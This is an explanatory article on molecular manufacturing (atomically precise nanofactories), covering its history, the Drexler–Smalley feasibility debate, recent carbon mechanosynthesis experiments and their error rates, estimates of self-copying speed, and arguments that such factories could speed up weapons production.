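# Molecular manufacturing and the rapid mass production of weapons: materials, management, software and heat as limits

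## What is molecular manufacturing, and why is it linked to weapons?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building large objects with atomic precision, under computer control, from small molecules of common elements. A nanofactory, an enclosed machine perhaps no bigger than a desktop appliance, would take in simple chemicals and a design file and produce a finished product. It could also make more nanofactories. Nobody has built one, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can. People who study war and catastrophe are interested in the idea because a factory that copies itself could, if it worked, arm a country much faster than today's industry does.

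Much of the literature prefers a newer name, atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that reviewed the dangers in 2015, treats the two names as roughly synonymous. "Nanotechnology" is a much broader term that covers most research on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). It includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (in which strands of DNA fold themselves in solution into a planned shape) and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM researchers once used to spell out the company's name in single atoms. None of these can produce large objects programmably, for example by making a machine part from an engineer's file, and Open Philanthropy uses that ability to distinguish APM from them.

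Present-day nanotechnology and the mature technology also differ in their level of risk. Snodin (2021), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, grants that the products of current nanotechnology research pose risks for society but does not count them as global catastrophic risks. A toxic nanoparticle is a problem for the regulators who already deal with toxic chemicals. Worries about war and tyranny concern only the mature technology.

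### Inside a nanofactory

Production would start with a feedstock of purified simple chemicals. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who originated the proposal, said in a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2015) that these molecules would be made of plentiful elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The feedstock would need to be pure because each device on the production line would handle one kind of molecule, and a different kind could jam the device or end up in the product.

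The next step, mechanosynthesis, separates the proposal from ordinary chemistry. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and a chemist picks the temperature, solvent and catalyst that favour the wanted reaction. In mechanosynthesis, a machine brings a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece, so its position determines which bonds form. Drexler's target is placement to about 0.1 nanometres, roughly two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins, is a partial precedent because it is atomically precise and makes atomically precise products. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, takes it as proof that the core idea is possible, but points out that no such proof exists for a fast, stiff, general-purpose factory.

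The devices would build small parts first. The essay *Molecular Manufacturing* describes one scheme that uses standard "nanoblocks". Each block is big enough to hold a motor, a computer or an assembler (a device that does mechanosynthesis), and small enough for one assembler to build in a few hours. Product designers would then work with blocks and mostly wouldn't need to think about atoms.

Convergent assembly joins the blocks into objects large enough for a person to pick up. Simple robotics push small blocks together into larger ones, larger machinery joins those, and so on. If the blocks are cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide and each stage joins eight into one cube of twice the width, seventeen stages produce a cube 13 centimetres across. It contains 8<sup>17</sup>, or about two million billion, of the original blocks.

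That number is why the proposal depends on massive parallelism. One assembler that needs hours per block would never finish. But a block can contain an assembler, so a factory with as many assemblers as the product has blocks need not be enormously bulkier than the product, and all the assemblers would work at once. The design also lends itself to self-copying, because a factory that consists of nanoblocks and makes nanoblocks could make a second factory as one of its products.

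### How the idea developed

Histories of the subject usually begin with the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" that no law of physics forbids arranging atoms one by one. He did not offer a factory design. Drexler (1986) popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny mobile assemblers that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist." Drexler expected them within about thirty years, according to the retrospective *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, and for a decade "nanotech" usually meant these machines.

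Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced the roaming assemblers with stiff machinery fixed in place, as on an ordinary production line, and supplied calculations for speed, strength and energy use. Drexler has since told Open Philanthropy that the case for such a factory is stronger than the case for the 1986 assemblers, and has called "atom by atom" construction a technically inaccurate popularisation. Both critics and admirers often have the 1986 version in mind, which is one reason the debate has been so muddled.

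Meanwhile, the meaning of "nanotechnology" drifted. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 and by 2015 was budgeting more than $1.5 billion a year for it, with no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) with Mike Treder in 2002 to study the consequences of molecular manufacturing, says that leaders of the new field turned against it partly because they feared its supposed dangers would frighten policymakers into cutting nanotechnology budgets generally. Phoenix is an interested party, and also names scepticism about feasibility as a cause.

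CRN did more than any other group to make molecular manufacturing a security issue. Its founders' main academic statement is *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, Phoenix and Treder (2008) identify the main danger as the availability and misuse of what the factories would make.

### Why attention moved from grey goo to weapons

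The public had heard about a different danger, grey goo, a hypothetical scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves out of natural materials until they have consumed the living world. Drexler raised it in 1986, when the machines under discussion were small, mobile and self-copying. The worry made some sense because a replicator that lives off its surroundings might escape, as a weed does.

To turn a nanofactory into grey goo, according to Phoenix, somebody would have to shrink it until it could move about and add an equally small and mobile feedstock processor, a compact and efficient computer for every machine, a system for harvesting raw material, and a body too small for people to clean up easily. A nanofactory needs none of this. It sits on a bench or in a building, runs on purified chemicals that somebody delivers, and stops when the deliveries stop. Drexler therefore holds that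 grey goo could not come about by accident. Phoenix and Drexler made the point at length in a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which showed that factories can be copied rapidly without free-living replicators.

Grey goo would also take a lot of effort for little gain. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, an article first published in The Conversation, observes that biology is far better at replication than machines are, and that anyone bent on destruction has easier options. These objections don't rule it out. Phoenix thinks it likely that someone will eventually try to make it, and Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether it could be done. But deliberate grey goo would be a weapon, and a difficult one to make, so it belongs within the weapons question as a low priority.

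Ordinary military production needs none of the extra inventions. A factory that can make a pump can probably make parts for a missile. Gubrud had already made a similar argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), contrasting the nuclear stalemate with the instability he expected from self-replicating military production. In 2014, Sandberg gave grey goo only a paragraph and named "rapid, cheap manufacturing of things like weapons" as the most obvious risk.

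### The weapons argument

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Nanofactories would make most of what modern industry makes, and more, from cheap and abundant inputs.
2. They would make more nanofactories from the same inputs, so production could grow by repeated doubling.
3. They would make trial parts on the spot, which shortens the cycle of designing, building and testing a new weapon.
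4. The whole industrial base could be very small, and so easy to hide.

If all four hold, a government or small group that started with one nanofactory, a supply of feedstock and some designs could have a large and novel arsenal before anyone else reacted. Open Philanthropy gives the first three as its reasons for concern, and its summary refers to "an extremely small manufacturing base." A small base would not necessarily be hidden.

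The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If a nanofactory can copy itself, its owner is not limited to one factory's output, because the stock of factories can double repeatedly. This is called exponential manufacturing, and the interval between doublings is the doubling time. In Phoenix's illustration, a factory that copies itself in a day becomes a billion factories in a month. The first premise also depends on the second. Cheap carbon does not make a cheap product if the machine that processes it is very expensive, and the main reason to expect a cheap machine is that another machine would have built it. The products need not be very cheap, either. Snodin's threshold for a consequential form of the technology is $1,000 per kilogram or less, which is far too expensive for structural steel, but a modern fighter aircraft costs several times that per kilogram.

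Rapid prototyping is plausible but easy to overstate. A factory that prints a new part in an hour saves the weeks a supplier would take, but engineers still have to decide what to print and find out whether it will work against an enemy who is also changing equipment. Treder went further in the 2005 essay *A Time to Prepare*, predicting weapons development fast enough to destabilise any arms race. That would require design and testing to speed up as well as production.

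Concealment gets harder as production grows. One desktop factory would be easy to hide, but the thousands or millions needed for an arsenal would require power, cooling, deliveries of feedstock and somewhere to put the products. The argument therefore looks strongest for a state, which controls territory and can restrict access to its sites, or for a small group that wants only a modest stock of weapons. It is less plausible for a small group with a vast secret arsenal.

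Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) nonetheless worried about that last case in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation that listed nanotechnology, which it defined as atomically precise manufacturing, alongside nuclear war and pandemics. They feared "the easy construction of large arsenals of weapons by small groups", whether of familiar types such as drones and cruise missiles or of new ones. They added that conflict could also become more likely if every country could make what it needed at home, because trade might collapse and remove one reason for keeping the peace. They thought the size of the risk would depend partly on whether small groups really could assemble an arsenal quickly, and on whether the same technology could be used for defence or surveillance. Cheap mass surveillance, they noted, might catch a secret rearmament, though it would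 bring dangers of its own.

Pamlin and Armstrong's evidence is thin in places. They treat the first 3D-printed gun, fired in 2013, as a sign that nanotechnology would very probably be used in weapons. The gun does show that some people will make weapons with any new tool, but it shows nothing about scale. Pamlin and Armstrong also acknowledge that molecular manufacturing might simply continue current trends, since industry makes up only about 30% of world output and its share is falling. That is a fair point about economics but a weak one about war, because weapons can decide a country's fate even when they are a small part of its economy.

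The agreement among these authors counts for less than it seems to, because they rely on many of the same people. For the claim about small groups and arsenals, Pamlin and Armstrong cite CRN, the organisation Phoenix and Treder founded. Open Philanthropy's review, which it labels a shallow investigation, is based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. The weapons argument comes largely from a few writers who have repeated and refined it since the 1990s. It is an inference from a design that does not exist, and has to be judged on its premises.

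Sandberg also worries that once governments can "print" weapons, along with the facilities to make more, a country might attack early for fear of falling too far behind. The strength of this first-strike incentive depends on how quickly a lead could grow, and therefore on what would slow the doubling of manufacturing capacity.

Materials, management, software and heat could limit the rapid mass production of weapons, even if nanofactories worked as their designers hope. A factory cannot put out more mass than it takes in, and some weapons need elements, such as uranium, that are far scarcer than carbon. Somebody, or some program, also has to manage a stock of factories that keeps doubling, which means finding sites, scheduling deliveries, tracing faults and directing output. Software limits what the factories can make, because a nanofactory cannot make a weapon without a tested design for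 it and the code to run it. Heat limits how fast the factories can run, because nearly all of the energy used to make each kilogram of product must either remain in the product as chemical energy or leave the factory as heat.

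## Does anything like it exist yet?

Nobody has built a nanofactory, or even a machine that could make a single working part for one. Some of the most advanced mechanosynthesis yet published comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The largest carbon pattern it reported in 2026 contains 18 atoms, while a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. People who debate whether molecular manufacturing is possible therefore rely mostly on theory and biology, plus a few experiments on tiny patches of very cold silicon.

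### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, an American chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". When two atoms bond, perhaps a dozen of their neighbours shift as well, and Smalley thought a machine would need a separate manipulator to control each atom. The fat-fingers problem was that manipulators are also made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them all in a space a nanometre across. The sticky-fingers problem was that an atom would bond to the manipulator carrying it, so the manipulator often couldn't release it in the right place.

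Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An enzyme holds molecules in the right positions and lets ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction, without gripping every atom. In the exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and nobody makes steel or crystalline silicon by chemistry in water, so a factory that relied on something like enzymes could make only what living cells make. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain neither enzymes nor water. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would carry reactive molecules to the workpiece. Smalley still insisted that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

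None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that this exchange had settled anything. Smalley did not show that a reactive molecule on a rigid holder needs a dozen other manipulators to control its reaction, and Drexler had no working example. The sticky-fingers objection is at least testable, because two bonds are under strain when a tool pulls away from a surface, and an experimenter can find out which one breaks.

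### Heat, stickiness and the choice of materials

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, raised a different objection in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He accepted that Drexler's rigid machinery broke no physical law but judged it the approach "least likely to deliver results". Engineers' usual methods fail at this scale for three reasons. Water behaves like a thick syrup, because viscosity matters far more than momentum. Molecules bombard every object from all sides, so it jiggles and flexes constantly (Brownian motion). Surfaces attract one another so strongly that moving parts tend to seize up. Living cells exploit the jiggling and the stickiness. Their molecules find partners by random collision, cling to them and change shape. Jones concluded that engineers should copy cells and use soft materials.

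The argument about syrupy water applies to tiny submarines in the bloodstream, but not to a nanofactory, whose machinery would be bolted down in a vacuum. Heat is harder to avoid, because it shakes a machine's own atoms. If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, its typical displacement is √(k<sub>B</sub>T/*s*), where T is the absolute temperature and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, well within Drexler's target of 0.1. A part a hundred times softer moves by about 0.2 nanometres and will often exceed that target. Drexler therefore proposes very stiff materials such as diamond, which solve the problem in theory. Friction between sliding surfaces has no comparably simple answer. Jones also pointed out that rigid nanomachinery lacks the decades of experience and commercial demand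 that silicon chips have had.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who has worked on moving atoms with microscopes, thought molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much he disagreed with Drexler, who also discusses only a limited range. The limit matters a good deal for the weapons argument, whose first premise is that a factory could make most of what modern industry makes. A factory that could work only in diamond and a few related solids might still make formidable structures and computers, but it would not make most industrial products. Engineers would have to redesign many products around the available materials or buy the missing parts elsewhere.

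### The official reviews

Two scientific academies looked briefly at the question in the 2000s. In a 2004 report on nanotechnology in general, Britain's Royal Society said it knew of no peer-reviewed work showing that such machines were possible, and of no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. Only two pages of the report deal with the subject. According to Open Philanthropy, those pages cite the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. They also seem to address the roaming assemblers of 1986 rather than a factory.

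The US National Academies devoted four pages to molecular manufacturing in 2006, after Congress asked for a review. Their committee did not identify specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them as a forecast. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something measurable.

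This was the more useful verdict, because speed and error rate determine whether a nanofactory could supply anyone with weapons. A machine that placed atoms perfectly but slowly would be a laboratory instrument, unable to produce weapons in quantity. Twenty years later, researchers have measured errors for a few reactions.

### One carbon transfer, step by step

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a flat sample. A voltage drives a tiny current across the gap, the current changes steeply with distance, and a computer turns the readings into a picture of the surface. The needle can also push atoms around, but operators seldom know exactly how the last few atoms on its end are arranged, and that arrangement affects the chemistry.

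CBN reversed the microscope's usual arrangement by putting the workpiece, the flat crystalline end of a silicon chip, on the moving probe. Below it is a second piece of silicon with tall molecules scattered thinly across it. When the chip passes over one of these upright molecules, the molecule acts as the needle and the instrument produces a picture of the chip. The same molecule can then react with the chip. Chemists make these molecules in bulk by ordinary synthesis, so their working ends are identical, and the operators can ignore any that have landed badly.

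The molecular tool that delivers carbon is built around adamantane, a small cage whose atoms are arranged as in diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs anchor the cage to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them so that they don't react too early.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe a transfer at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C, in an ultra-high vacuum:

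1. The operators start with a chip whose surface silicon atoms each hold a hydrogen atom, which makes them unreactive. With voltage pulses they knock off two hydrogens on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon. This leaves two reactive sites.
2. They shift the chip so that the tool faces an unimportant area, and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The exposed carbon is now highly reactive.
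3. They line up the carbon pair under the midpoint between the two sites, set the voltage to zero and switch off the feedback that normally controls the gap. From here only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, then take a picture. If nothing has changed they try again, 0.05 nanometres deeper.
5. At some depth the outer carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.
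6. The pair tips over and its free end bonds to the second silicon atom, so that it bridges the trough.
7. The operators move the chip over a fresh molecule and take a close-up to check the result.

The microscope doesn't show the fifth and sixth steps as they happen, so Cowie and colleagues reconstructed them by simulation. They identified the product by matching its picture to a simulated one and ruling out other structures. This is reasonable evidence, though less direct than a photograph would be.

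The fifth step, in which the tool has to release its carbon, tests Smalley's "sticky finger" objection. In the experiments the carbon nearly always stayed on the chip, although the team calculated that the germanium–carbon bond that has to break is very slightly stronger than the silicon–carbon bond that has to hold (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts). This answers Smalley for one reaction, since a single tool is enough and it does let go. The result also supports the National Academies' caution, because the bond energies alone would suggest that the tool should keep its carbon slightly more often than it releases it.

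### How often it worked

Cowie and colleagues then repeated the transfer. A second carbon pair can go beside the first, and a pair can also attach to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. The team counted the results for a sequence of four transfers that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Task for the tool | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
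|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair, next to that chain | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. The team also placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. Placed pairs showed no visible change over days to weeks of use at 4 kelvin.

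In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon, and in one it apparently pulled out a silicon atom. The last task also had its own fault, in which the new carbon seems to have bonded to the finished chain beside it, either immediately or after the transfer. That task's lower success rate could partly be chance, since there were only 32 attempts. But a fault caused by crowding is worrying this early, because the parts of a solid product would have neighbours on every side.

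Preparing the surface made a large difference. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, the company's June paper, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same carbon-carrying tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to block unwanted sites. Only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, delivered carbon. In many other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The delivered carbon could settle into more than one arrangement, and the team could aim for a particular structure through only about five consecutive steps.

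They then designed a tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to sit on the surface. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms one at a time.

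This is impressive chemistry, and the design principle is encouraging, since a small change to a molecule made reliable an operation that had worked about half the time. But the operation removes atoms, and a factory must mostly add them. A run of 100 successes is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The June paper comes entirely from current or former affiliates of CBN, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. CBN treats the underlying data as its intellectual property but will consider academic requests for them.

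These experiments are still far from a nanofactory. Each carbon-carrying molecule works only once, and the operators then move to another, but a factory would have to reload its tools. The carbon structures are about one layer high and sit on silicon. Neither team used a tool to make another tool. Blue and colleagues describe the method as a prerequisite for eventual products, which seems about right.

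### What a 7% failure rate does

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. At 93% per step, nine steps all succeed about 52% of the time, so patient operators can make a nine-pair pattern. A hundred steps all succeed about 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 tries.

A nanofactory's smallest standard parts would need far more than a hundred steps. A solid diamond cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide, the size of the blocks in the assembly scheme described earlier, contains about 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> atoms. Placing them in pairs would take some 90 billion steps. For an even chance of a flawless cube, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.69 divided by the number of steps, or one in 130 billion. That number is not a specification, because a real part would be partly hollow and a good design would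 tolerate some flaws. But the gap is about ten orders of magnitude, and moderate tolerance for flaws would not close it.

Better tools will narrow the gap, but the rest of the improvement would have to come from error correction, which means noticing a mistake, undoing it and trying again. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *c* of failures gets repaired, the remaining failure rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Repairing 99% of the mistakes in CBN's first task would leave a failure rate of 0.07% per step. A hundred-step structure would then come out right about 93% of the time, but a million-step structure essentially never would.

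Each part of that correction is hard. CBN detects mistakes by taking a picture after every attempt. This works in a laboratory but would be far too slow in a factory, which would need a quick mechanical test instead. Each kind of mistake needs its own tool to undo it, and that tool must not damage the sound structure around it. The correction can itself go wrong. The sequence also has to stop before the next layer buries the fault.

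When one removal left a loose silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues picked it up with another tool, which they call "a preliminary form of error correction". Error correction is still limited even in an older and larger field. Since 2003 physicists have been able to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon, and they have made working transistors from them. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that atoms in such a strongly bonded solid usually can't be moved after they land, so the placement must be right first time. Operators can put a hydrogen atom back if they removed the wrong one, but no established technique corrects a misplaced phosphorus atom. Writing speed, throughput and the reliability of the microscope's tip also remain open problems after some three decades of work by many groups.

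A factory could instead build small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones. With a 93% success rate per step, this works for parts that take nine steps, since each good one needs about two tries, but not for parts that take a hundred, which would need about 1,400. The factory would then have to join the good parts into larger products, and some of those joins would fail too.

Living cells already correct errors in layers. When a cell copies its DNA, the copying enzyme picks a wrong letter about once in every 100,000 letters. The enzyme checks each letter it adds and removes most of the wrong ones. A separate repair system then catches most of the remaining errors, which lowers the final rate to about one in a billion. Cells do this with soft molecules in warm water. Nobody has demonstrated the equivalent for stiff structures in a vacuum, though it doesn't seem to violate any known physical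 law.

### An AI at the controls

The work also takes a lot of patience, and AI has begun to help with that. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee trained to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper with a conventional tunnelling microscope. An image-recognition program finds the molecules in a picture of the surface, and a second program assigns each one to a target position. A third, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), chooses the voltage, current and speed with which the tip drags the molecule. The system then takes another picture, scores the result and repeats the cycle.

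Its largest structure was a lattice of 37 molecules, designed to make electrons in the copper surface behave as they do in graphene, a single sheet of carbon. Measurements confirmed that they did. The build took about 900 iterations over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which carries the US Department of Energy's announcement of the work. That is about 24 iterations per molecule.

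Narasimha and colleagues call their process semi-automated. An operator had to recondition the tip when it changed shape and the molecules started moving the wrong way. The AZoNano announcement mentions this further down, but its opening overstates the automation by describing more than 25 hours of work without a human operator.

A group in Delft made a larger structure than this lattice in 2016, storing a kilobyte of data (about 8,000 bits) in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on a surface. Oak Ridge's contribution is to automate part of a skilled and tedious job. The tip slides whole molecules across the copper without bonding them into a solid, so this isn't mechanosynthesis. Each manipulation took roughly a minute, compared with the million or more operations per second that Drexler proposed for each device in a nanofactory. Similar software could plausibly run CBN's microscope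 and increase the number of experiments per day, but one tip still couldn't match the output of trillions of tips.

### The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler is famous for diamond gears but prefers to start with soft materials, as do Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about building with microscopes. Biological molecules are attractive because a test tube of DNA can assemble billions of copies of a structure at once, while a tunnelling microscope builds one thing at a time.

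DNA origami is the clearest example. A designer takes a long single strand of DNA, typically several thousand letters, and orders a couple of hundred short strands that each match two or more separate stretches of it. When the mixture is heated and slowly cooled, the short strands bind to those stretches and pull the long strand into the planned shape, often about 100 nanometres across. Random jostling, which interferes with rigid mechanisms, brings the strands together without a machine to position them, as Jones recommended.

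Proteins are harder to design but more capable, since they can catalyse reactions and form tighter, stiffer structures. This part of the field has moved quickly. AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict how a chain of amino acids will fold, and other software now designs new proteins to specification. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold.

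On Drexler's plan, engineers would first use such molecules to build simple devices that hold and position other molecules. Those devices would build others from tougher materials, which would in turn build stiffer ones, until the machinery could work without water. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI quickly following a similar route, but the pseudonymous blogger titotal has argued that the idea is implausible. Researchers have taken some early steps, such as in 2018, when a group at the Technical University of Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long. But in 2022 Snodin noted that nobody had yet demonstrated positional assembly with large protein structures, which may be the first real step.

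Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones, and the spring formula gives some support to his doubt. A floppy arm at room temperature wanders by more than the spacing between atoms. It can bring two molecules together and let their shapes guide them into place, as enzymes do, but it can't target a single atom on a diamond surface. Moving from soft machines to hard ones therefore requires a series of intermediate materials, each stiff enough to make the next and possible to make with the one before it. Nobody has worked out that series in enough detail to test it.

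The soft route could still be important even if the transition never happens. Jones expected it to produce useful nanoscale devices sooner than any alternative. But devices that assemble themselves in water would be a different technology from a nanofactory, with different products, and most of the argument about rapidly printed arsenals would not apply to them.

### When might it arrive?

In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a consequential form of molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone all thought it was further off. The decade has passed without a nanofactory, but the investment and agreement didn't come either, so the forecast hasn't really been tested. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of consensus. Jones blamed it mainly on the difficulty of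 the science, though he granted that ambitious projects struggle for funding. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

Snodin's 2022 estimates are the most explicit. Snodin gave about a 50% chance that a fast, stiff, complex factory of Drexler's type is possible in principle, but only a 5–25% chance that it is possible to make a version cheap and productive enough to transform industry. The range was 20–70% for a broader category that includes other designs with similar capabilities. If that broader technology is possible, Snodin's median date for it was around 2110. In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

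Snodin put the chance that the nanotechnology arrives by 2040 at 4–5%. Between 1 and 2 percentage points of that came from the possibility that it arrives without help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other 3 points came from multiplying a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that it then arrives before 2040. Snodin warned that all these numbers were rough guesses and could change.

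The 16% predates ChatGPT and the AI progress that followed, and it now looks low. Replacing it with 50% and leaving the other two factors unchanged raises the AI-assisted part from 3% to 10%. This is only a recalculation, and the 40% is the least certain of the three factors, because it depends on a very capable AI being able to get through a long programme of experiments in a few years.

The other change is that CBN has placed carbon at a chosen site with 93% success. Snodin knew of the company's project in 2022 and didn't consider microscopes the most promising approach, but thought surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for nanotechnology to arrive early. CBN's result is that kind of progress, so it justifies a somewhat higher estimate for the microscope route, but not a dramatically higher one, because the gap in error rate is still ten orders of magnitude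 and the work still takes place at 4 kelvin.

Snodin also expected years of visible development before any nanofactory. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed agreed that someone who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government ran a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. CBN is a mild counterexample, because outsiders knew the company was working on mechanosynthesis years before it published these transfers but had little way of knowing how well the work was going.

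## How fast could a nanofactory copy itself?

Drexler's target is for a nanofactory to copy itself in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. A more detailed design by Phoenix would take roughly nine to fifteen hours. Animals of similar weight typically take most of a year to reproduce. The nanofactory estimates differ this much because nobody knows how fast the smallest machines would run, or how many kinds of part a factory would need to copy itself.

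### Why small machines work faster

At a constant speed of movement, a machine's operating frequency is inversely proportional to its size. A robot arm whose tip travels at one metre per second can make about one metre-long movement each second. An arm small enough to make movements 100 nanometres long can make about ten million per second at the same speed.

If an arm and the parts it handles are shrunk to a tenth of their length, each weighs a thousandth as much. One movement still shifts the same fraction of the arm's weight, but the arm makes ten times as many movements in the same time. A thousand of these arms working in parallel therefore weigh as much as the original and do ten times the work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two designers of such systems, quotes Drexler's version of the rule from the 2003 exchange with Smalley, that making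 the moving parts a million times smaller makes a factory a million times more productive for its mass.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gives a much steeper rule, in which productivity relative to mass rises with the inverse fourth power of size. The rule assumes tools that add the same few atoms per movement whatever their size. A tool a tenth as long weighs a thousandth as much and moves ten times as often, so its productivity relative to mass is 10,000 times higher. Tunnelling microscopes would therefore make a poor factory, because they are enormous compared with the atoms they move. But ordinary factories use large machines to handle large parts, so Drexler's rule is a fairer way to compare a nanofactory with today's industry.

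The bigger machines that join blocks would be slower, but they would have fewer pieces to join. Freitas and Merkle describe a factory with 30 assembly stages, running from one nanometre to one metre. If the largest machine takes 100 seconds per object, machines half its size take 50 seconds and machines a quarter of its size take 25, so the first finished object comes out after about 200 seconds. On these assumptions, the factory could produce its own volume in about half an hour.

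Large factories would still copy themselves more slowly than small ones. Doubling the width of such a factory makes it eight times as heavy but only four times as productive, so it takes twice as long to make its own mass. J. Storrs Hall, another designer in the field, proved this for any factory whose stages are scale models of one another. In Freitas and Merkle's example, a factory 1,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long. It would therefore be faster to copy small factories and build large ones only at the end.

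### How many devices would it take?

Open Philanthropy lists the performance targets in *Nanosystems*. Each device would carry out more than a million operations per second. Together, the devices would build a 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds, and a production system could double its own capital stock in the same time.

These targets are arithmetically consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. In the popular description by Drexler that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, each operation adds two atoms. At a million operations per second, one device places 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> atoms in 10,000 seconds, so assembling a kilogram in that time takes 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices.

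If the factory itself also weighs 1 kg, each device can account for 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> atoms of it. That allowance has to cover the device plus its share of the conveyors, computers, walls and joining machinery. In general,

copying time = (atoms of machinery per device) ÷ (atoms placed per device per second).

Drexler's design for a bare robot arm, without its motors or working tip, contains about four million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle estimate that his complete self-copying assembler would contain about a billion. A factory could use twenty times as many atoms as that assembler for every device and still meet the target.

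The doubtful assumption is the speed, a million operations per second for each device. At the pace of Oak Ridge's microscope, roughly one manipulation a minute, the same factory would need about 19,000 years to copy itself. The assumed speed would also leave each device a millionth of a second to fetch a fresh tool, position it, complete the reaction and deal with any mistake. Drexler's calculations suggest that stiff machinery could move that fast, but they can't establish that the reactions would happen quickly enough.

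### Phoenix's tabletop factory

*Nanosystems* left much of the factory unspecified, including the robots that would join the blocks and how to control them. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, tried to supply the missing details. The paper assumes the hardest component, a "fabricator" about 200 nanometres across that can build any small device as complicated as itself, and works out how to combine enormous numbers of them.

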